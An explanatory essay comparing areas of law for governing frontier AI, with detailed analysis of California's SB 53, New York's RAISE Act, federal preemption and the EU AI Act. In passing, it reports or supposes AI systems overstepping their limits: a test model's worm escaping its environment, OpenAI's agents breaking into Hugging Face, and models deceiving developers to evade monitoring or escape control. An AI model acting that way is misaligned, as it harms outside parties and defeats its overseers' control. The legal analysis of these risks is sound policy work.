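# Which areas of law matter most for governing advanced AI: regulation, liability, intellectual property and international law compared

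## How law reaches AI developers, and how areas of law can be compared

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. No single code of law governs these companies. Legislatures and agencies write rules for them, families sue them over deaths and injuries, authors sue them over the books used to train the models, and governments negotiate treaties about the technology. Some lawyers choose among these areas of law with the aim of lowering catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or enormous damage from people misusing AI or from AI acting against its operators' intentions. Their working years are limited, so time they spend in one area is time they can't spend in another. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, argued in its 2021 research agenda that setting priorities in this way is important in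 legal research and that too few people do it.

### Four areas of law

The four main areas differ in who makes the rules, who can enforce them, and whether anyone has to suffer harm first.

| Area | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Before or after harm | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Legislatures and agencies | Public authorities | Before: a breach is enough | Fines, orders to stop or withdraw a product, sometimes prosecution |
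| Liability | Mostly judges, case by case; legislatures can change the rules | The injured, by suing | After, though the threat works earlier | Damages |
| Intellectual property | Mostly legislatures, with courts settling the limits | Owners of works, inventions and secrets, by suing | After copying or theft, with no physical injury needed | Damages and court orders to stop |
| International law | States, by agreement | Mostly the states themselves, each at home | Usually before | Diplomatic and economic pressure; domestic penalties where a state has passed them |

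Regulation means rules that legislatures or agencies set in advance and public authorities enforce. For example, a statute might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A company that skipped the test would pay a fine even if the model never hurt anyone. In the United States, both Congress and the states can pass such statutes, and federal law can displace state law (preemption). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, expects the federal government to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world because it has jurisdiction over the leading companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. It also says that the states move much more quickly. Export controls, which limit sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, are also regulation, although their targets are abroad.

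Liability is the duty to pay the people one has injured, and courts enforce it after the harm. It comes mainly from tort law, and each American state has its own version. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress that tort law is broad because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, so AI developers can already be sued without a new statute.

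Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if they took all reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Product liability is a set of special rules that make manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products.

Of these, only negligence clearly applies to American AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In the European Union, a directive that member states must write into national law by December 2026 classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in *AI Product Liability* (2026). The classification affects what a trial examines. Product liability focuses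 on unsafe features of the product, while negligence, as a commentary in the legal publication Lawfare argues, focuses on the conduct of the people who built it.

Product liability may not cover harm from a model that has not been sold. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers, while assessing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Because the company has sold nothing, the owners of those machines probably have no product liability claim and would have to show negligence. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap wherever a model does harm without a commercial sale, for instance when someone steals it or when the developer uses it only in-house. This gap is serious for catastrophic risk because a developer may hold its most dangerous model for months before selling it.

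A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's worth. And judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think an enormous award would be unfair. Partly for these reasons, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. But the two areas are more connected than they appear in the table. A court that finds a developer broke a safety statute will often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a lawyer who helps draft a good statute also helps future plaintiffs.

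Intellectual property law gives people exclusive rights over things they have written, invented or kept secret. AI developers encounter copyright most often, because training a model involves copying large amounts of text. The victims of the escaped worm would have no copyright claim. A novelist might have one if the company had copied her book for training, whether or not the model had harmed anyone. Trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner keeps it secret, is more relevant to safety. It gives a developer a remedy against someone who steals a model, and also a reason to resist publishing how the model works.

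International law consists mainly of treaties, which bind only the states that agree to them. A treaty normally reaches a private company through the company's own government, which has to pass a matching law and enforce it, so the process is slow. But of the four areas of law, only international law allows rival governments to promise each other that they will restrain their own companies.

### Where law can intervene, from chips to users

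These areas of law can affect many firms besides those that train models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, traces AI from the silicon to the eventual harm and identifies seven stages at which policy can intervene. It sorts by role rather than by company because one company can play several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, holds data through YouTube, trains models and sells applications.

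The first stage is chip design and manufacturing. Nvidia controls 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. Governments therefore have few firms to watch at this stage, and export controls take advantage of that. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already meter each customer's use and can cut a customer off at once. The first Trump administration and then the Biden administration moved to make them verify the identity of foreign customers. At the data stage, Illinois requires consent before a company collects biometric data, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has in egregious cases ordered companies to delete models they built on misused data.

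Model developers are the fourth stage, and lawmakers often target them with duties to publish safety reports, test models, report incidents or submit to audits. The next stage is the businesses that turn models into applications, which families have sued over suicides. The stage after that is the platforms a wrongdoer would need to act in the physical world. Someone who has persuaded a model to explain how to make a poison still has to buy the ingredients, so a marketplace that checks its buyers can stop an attack that every earlier safeguard missed. End users are the last stage, and ordinary criminal and tort law already covers much of what they might do.

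In Curl and Rozenshtein's view, lawmakers face the same trade-offs wherever they intervene. One is between preventing harm and responding to it. Responding lets society learn from what went wrong and adjust, while prevention requires lawmakers to predict dangers and tempts them to write rules that are too broad. The case for prevention is stronger when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy. Most catastrophes would be both, which is a reason to expect more from rules that apply before release than from damages afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability both responds to harm and helps prevent it, because a company that expects to pay damages later has a motive to be careful now.

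Upstream controls, such as bans on exporting advanced chips, are also blunter than downstream rules for applications and platforms. An export ban holds back climate modelling as much as weapons development, because a chip maker cannot know what its customers will compute. Downstream rules can forbid a particular use and leave the rest alone, but then somebody has to monitor the uses, at a scale where even a small error rate means millions of mistakes. Curl and Rozenshtein place model developers on the downstream, more precise side. That is debatable for the most dangerous abilities, since a developer deciding whether to release a model knows little more than the chip maker about who will eventually use it. Upstream controls have the clear advantage of working against foreign or anonymous wrongdoers whom no court can reach. But they depend on dangerous models needing a great deal of computing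 power, so they grow weaker as better algorithms reduce the amount.

Curl and Rozenshtein draw on the finding from criminology that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. They infer that money for monitoring may achieve more than higher fines. A lawmaker should therefore ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the sanction is large enough to matter. Liability seems to offer little certainty that a careless developer will be held responsible. A plaintiff has to trace her injury to a model and to the developer's carelessness, and someone whose bank password was stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved.

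Curl and Rozenshtein classify as liability the suits that California's attorney general can bring under SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, for penalties of up to $1 million. These suits belong under regulation, because a public officer brings them and they don't require anyone to have been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein deliberately cover the harms of using AI and not those of making it, so they leave out disputes over copyrighted training data, apart from a short passage on collective licensing. They discuss trade secrets mainly as something that disclosure rules might expose, and mention treaties only in passing. Their map is therefore a good guide to regulation and liability but a poor one to intellectual property and international law.

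### Three tests and the value of one more lawyer

To choose which interventions to work on, lawyers can slightly adapt three tests that people use to compare global problems. Relevance is how much catastrophic risk would fall if legal work in an area succeeded. Tractability is how likely additional legal work is to change the outcome. Neglectedness is how little skilled legal work an area receives compared with what it could use.

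The tests come from a method that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours refined. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* relevance goes by the name of scale and tractability by that of solvability. Each is a fraction, and the essay *Against neglectedness*, which argues that the method gives neglectedness too much weight, writes the fractions out. With lawyers as the resource, they are:

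- Relevance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in legal work
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in legal work ÷ one extra lawyer

When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra lawyer. A score near zero on any one factor therefore brings the product close to zero. For example, a highly relevant area of law is not worth working on if nothing in it can change.

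The result is the value of adding one more lawyer to an area, which can differ greatly from the value of the area itself. Childhood vaccination, for example, is among the most effective things anyone does for global health, but a new donor can add little because governments and large foundations already pay for it. People take the best opportunities first, so each addition to a crowded field achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that if one of two equally large problems receives ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder. The rule follows if progress grows with the logarithm of effort, because the gain from one more lawyer is then proportional to 1/*R*, where *R* is the number already at work.

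As an invented example, suppose complete success in area A would remove 10 units of catastrophic risk, and complete success in area B would remove 2. Suppose also that doubling the number of lawyers in either area would achieve 5 percent of that area's possible reduction. If A has 1,000 lawyers, doubling them would remove 0.5 units, or 0.0005 units per added lawyer. If B has 10 lawyers, doubling them would remove 0.1 units, or 0.01 units per added lawyer. Each added lawyer would therefore remove twenty times as much risk in B, even though A is five times as important.

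This reasoning suits an individual better than a movement. If 500 lawyers followed it, B would have too many people and A too few, so a funder or a large group should spread its people over several areas. Aptitude also matters. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median, a difference that could outweigh the gap between A and B.

The tests are hard to apply to law. The label "AI law" is too broad to show which laws are relevant. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in the American states in 2025, on everything from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and newspapers describe both Colorado's statute on biased automated decisions and California's on catastrophic risk as landmark AI legislation. An area's score also depends on where its boundaries are drawn, since a narrow, promising topic will score higher than the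 broad field that contains it. It is also hard to decide which lawyers to count as working on catastrophic risk. The House of Representatives subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name spends most of its AI work on copyright and patents, as 80,000 Hours points out, so its staff add little to the legal work on catastrophic risk. Lawyers whom developers pay to defeat a safety rule should presumably be subtracted from the total.

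Very small fields can be an exception to diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours says that when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, each newcomer may make the others more effective. In that case, the tenth lawyer in area B would be more valuable than the first.

These numbers are only rough. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, with two points for each tenfold increase, and adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference in impact. Area B's twentyfold advantage is about 2.6 points, so by that standard its lead is uncertain.

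## California's SB 53: a state transparency law for frontier developers

In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to do what they have published. It doesn't require them to reach any particular level of safety or let the state stop them from releasing a dangerous model.

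### From liability to disclosure

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a law based on liability, SB 1047. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The duty of reasonable care would in effect have written the standard of negligence into statute. If a breach caused harm or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

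The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. In his veto message, Newsom instead wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness because it also focuses on the largest models.

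Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and they recommended "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies would check the claims. Wiener adopted the idea in July 2025 and announced it in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime that can improve later laws.

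*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying then weakened the bill further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and withheld assessments of models in internal use from the public. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, so developers do not have to report many near misses.

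These changes are good evidence that legal work on such a bill can make a difference, since a few words determined what the state would learn. The bill's official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic also supported it. A small number of people therefore got a statute on catastrophic risk through the most populous state's legislature, though their opponents heavily influenced the final text.

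### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

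**Published frameworks.** A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe, for example, how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses in-house will circumvent oversight. The legislature left the content to the company, but a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, even if nobody gets hurt. This duty is the main advance on the voluntary frameworks that the major developers already had. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

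Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller companies need to include little more than the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact them. Large companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

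**Internal use.** Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Product liability may not apply to a model that a company hasn't sold, so SB 53 covers a risk that the courts might not address. The public doesn't see these summaries because the legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

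**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

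SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. It may also have to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

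These terms are strong, but they cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. Retaliation claims are still the only part of SB 53 that lawyers in private practice can take to court, since only the attorney general can sue for the other penalties.

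All of these duties depend on how the legislature defined catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

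This definition covers the scenarios that worry safety researchers most, but it doesn't seem to cover a hacker who uses a model to black out a city and supervises each step, because the model acts under human oversight and never escapes control. It also excludes a fall in a company's share price and harms that build up one victim at a time, however many victims there are.

### Testing the compute threshold

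Training compute is an attractive legal trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts and it has been a rough guide to a model's ability. Legislators chose 10^26 operations, expecting the best models to pass that level soon. In early 2025, Anthropic said that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below it but that future models would be much bigger, according to a writer quoted in Willison (2025).

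That expectation has proved partly wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so a difference from SB 53's counting method doesn't explain why it is so low. Earlier, by an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model.

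SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, even if most of its models fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, because one model above it is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models, so a company can be covered while several of its most capable products are not. For models below the threshold, the statute merely encourages developers to report incidents. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone left the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

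The threshold is also hard to check. Developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. An official who relied on public estimates could have assumed that SB 53 covered a model when it didn't. If deterrence depends on the chance of being caught, as Curl and Rozenshtein argue, the law has a serious defect, because only the company knows whether the law applies.

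Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, the level at which the European Union already presumes a model poses systemic risk. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that this would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. The objection is weak against a law like SB 53, because developers with revenue below $500 million don't need a framework and the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

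A better objection is that a lower threshold would soon be out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, about two years of progress would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold, since 3^2 is 9. The legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time the law would cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

Measuring ability directly is difficult. Kaplan discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. Loss helps forecast a model's strength, but it doesn't reflect what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and coding. A threshold based on loss could therefore miss a dangerous improvement.

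A simpler fix would be to apply the duties to all of a large frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already works roughly like this, since it protects reports about any foundation model a frontier developer makes. The change would add paperwork for harmless models, but these companies can easily handle it, and they could cover a weak model in a page.

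By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered. Only the legislature can change them, but a lawyer who drafts a workable definition can now submit it through an official process.

### The penalty cap and enforcement so far

SB 53 caps the penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue threshold for counting as a large developer, and the leading companies earn far more than the threshold. *the anthropic trajectory* (2026), a blog's survey of the company, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $35 billion to $40 billion in May 2026. If that is about right, the maximum penalty for one violation equalled roughly 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

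The fine alone therefore can't deter much. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, delaying it one day for a safety test costs ten times the maximum penalty for skipping the test. Fines for several violations could add up, though the statute gives no rule for counting violations. SB 1047 was better in this respect because its penalty grew with the cost of training. For the cheapest model it covered, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $10 million.

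SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place, so an injured person could cite a company's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of negligence. The company also couldn't easily argue that a safety standard it wrote itself is unrealistic. These effects probably matter more than the fine, but they depend on someone finding out about the breach.

SB 53 has seen little enforcement so far, and no penalty under it appears to have been publicly reported. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services was still preparing its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Until it was ready, developers had to use contact details on the office's website. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027.

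On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under laws older than SB 53, with claims of public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). SB 53 provides neither remedy for unsafe testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. SB 53 could strengthen later deception claims, since prosecutors can compare a company's published frameworks and transparency reports with what it did.

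Companies have plenty of legal help. Firms such as Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), were explaining the new duties to clients within weeks. Far fewer people seem to be working on how the state should interpret the companies' frameworks and sort the incident reports. Singer and colleagues expect early decisions on these questions to shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, where a single knowledgeable official could make a big difference.

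### New York's RAISE Act

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have now followed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a stricter bill than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. Its main duties take effect in January 2027.

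| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
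| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York also differs from California in creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. This may prove more important than the higher fines, because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning powerful companies, while the California agency that receives reports has mainly dealt with fires, floods and earthquakes.

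### Can Washington or the courts displace state law?

State laws on frontier AI are worth less legal effort if they are unlikely to last. Congress can preempt them by statute. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so the order instead directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, threatens some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones. A year later, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin still treated a court challenge to California's frontier rules as a future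 danger, and a bigger one than preemption by Congress.

One argument in such a case would be that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules affect companies and customers across the country. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The challenge to SB 53 looks weak because the law treats Californian and outside developers alike and mostly requires them to produce documents.

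Compelled speech is a more serious problem. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that the safety framework requirement likewise forces it to take positions on a disputed subject. In December 2025, xAI made a compelled-speech claim against another California statute, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

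California can reply that courts have long allowed states to require factual disclosures about a company's own products, and that SB 53 lets each company choose its own standards. The outcome for the published frameworks is uncertain. The confidential incident reports and whistleblower protections should be safer because they involve much less public speech. The legislature also made the parts of SB 53 separable, so the rest could stand if a court struck down the framework requirement.

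The political argument behind the litigation is that there should be one national rule. A model is the same product in every state, yet its developer may face different deadlines in California and New York after a single incident. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons that no state can match. And it is odd for California's voters to set policy on a risk that everyone shares. Even Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports, but it supported SB 53 because AI development would not pause until the federal government acted.

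Wiener replies that the federal government can't reasonably do nothing about AI and also tell the states to do nothing. This seems right while there is no national rule, and Congress has bills before it but has passed none. Preemption now would remove three transparency laws without replacing them. A federal law could also set a minimum and let states go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants such a minimum and opposes broad preemption, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. SB 53 already leaves room for one, since the Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

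The patchwork objection is also weaker for disclosure than for other rules. A developer can write one framework that satisfies every state and meet the shortest reporting deadline, but it couldn't obey two states that gave opposite orders about the same model. Such a conflict is becoming more likely because Newsom has proposed going well beyond SB 53. His proposal would let California order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, subject every major developer to independent evaluation, and cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems.

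These proposals are much more relevant to catastrophic risk than a published framework because they would let the state stop a dangerous activity. Wiblin argues that California can act sooner than Congress, where supporters would need enough votes to override a presidential veto, and that companies could not move their researchers out of the state within months. The legislature returns on December 7, 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Lawyers would have to draft the new powers with a different legal challenge in mind, because an order to shut down a model is less open to a compelled-speech claim than a duty to publish but burdens interstate commerce far more.

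## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Most of the act regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter regulates general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that chapter applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers have had to comply with the rules since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the European market, which no Californian official can do under SB 53.

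### Two tiers of duty

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model, which the Commission's guidelines define as one that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). The company that offers the model, its "provider", must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

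The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It is much broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths. The Commission's examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harmful manipulation.

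The *EU AI Act* presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Any of Anthropic's 2026 models that falls between the two thresholds is in the EU's upper tier but is not subject to SB 53's duties on new releases. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results, number of users and the tools it can operate. This partly addresses the problem of efficient training, because officials can add a dangerous model trained with less compute to the upper tier without a new statute.

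A provider in the upper tier has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties go further than SB 53's, because a company can break EU law by managing a risk badly, regardless of what it promised. But the act doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough.

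### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives much of the detail missing from the Act. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Duty in the act | What a company that signs the safety chapter promises |
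|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test for named dangers, usually with independent outside evaluators |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Send a first report within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm |
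| Provide adequate cybersecurity | Protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, against outside hackers and disloyal employees |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

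Meta still has to obey the act. Under *Article 55*, a company that neither follows an approved code nor complies with an official European standard can design its own methods, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that such a company can also expect more information requests, and more detailed ones.

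The code may come to define the law even for companies that reject it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports a November 2026 interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the act. Article 55 explicitly requires only evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The firmer commitment to outside evaluators comes from the code. If the Commission treats the code as the normal standard of care, Meta will find it hard to defend anything much weaker.

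### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. These systems are classified by how people use them, such as in hiring, and not by how capable the underlying model is. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, were delayed by a year to August 2, 2028.

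The omnibus didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, found that it didn't roll back anything already in force and added two bans, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Its delay of other rules is therefore a small loss for efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. The delay may have helped a little by letting officials concentrate on models first, although Christoph notes that the omnibus also gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

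### The AI Office's powers and their limits

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks fail, it can formally request documents and information. It can fine a company just for refusing, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes.

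If the answers are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider may have to give evaluators access to everything its own employees can see, including source code and weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. With this access, officials could check a provider's safety claims, which Californian officials mostly cannot do.

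The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the $35 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in May 2026 would be just over $1 billion, about a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

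Companies have substantial procedural rights. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company's outside lawyers and experts can see nearly the whole file. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, which the company can then challenge in the EU's courts. A contested case could easily last longer than the commercial life of the model involved.

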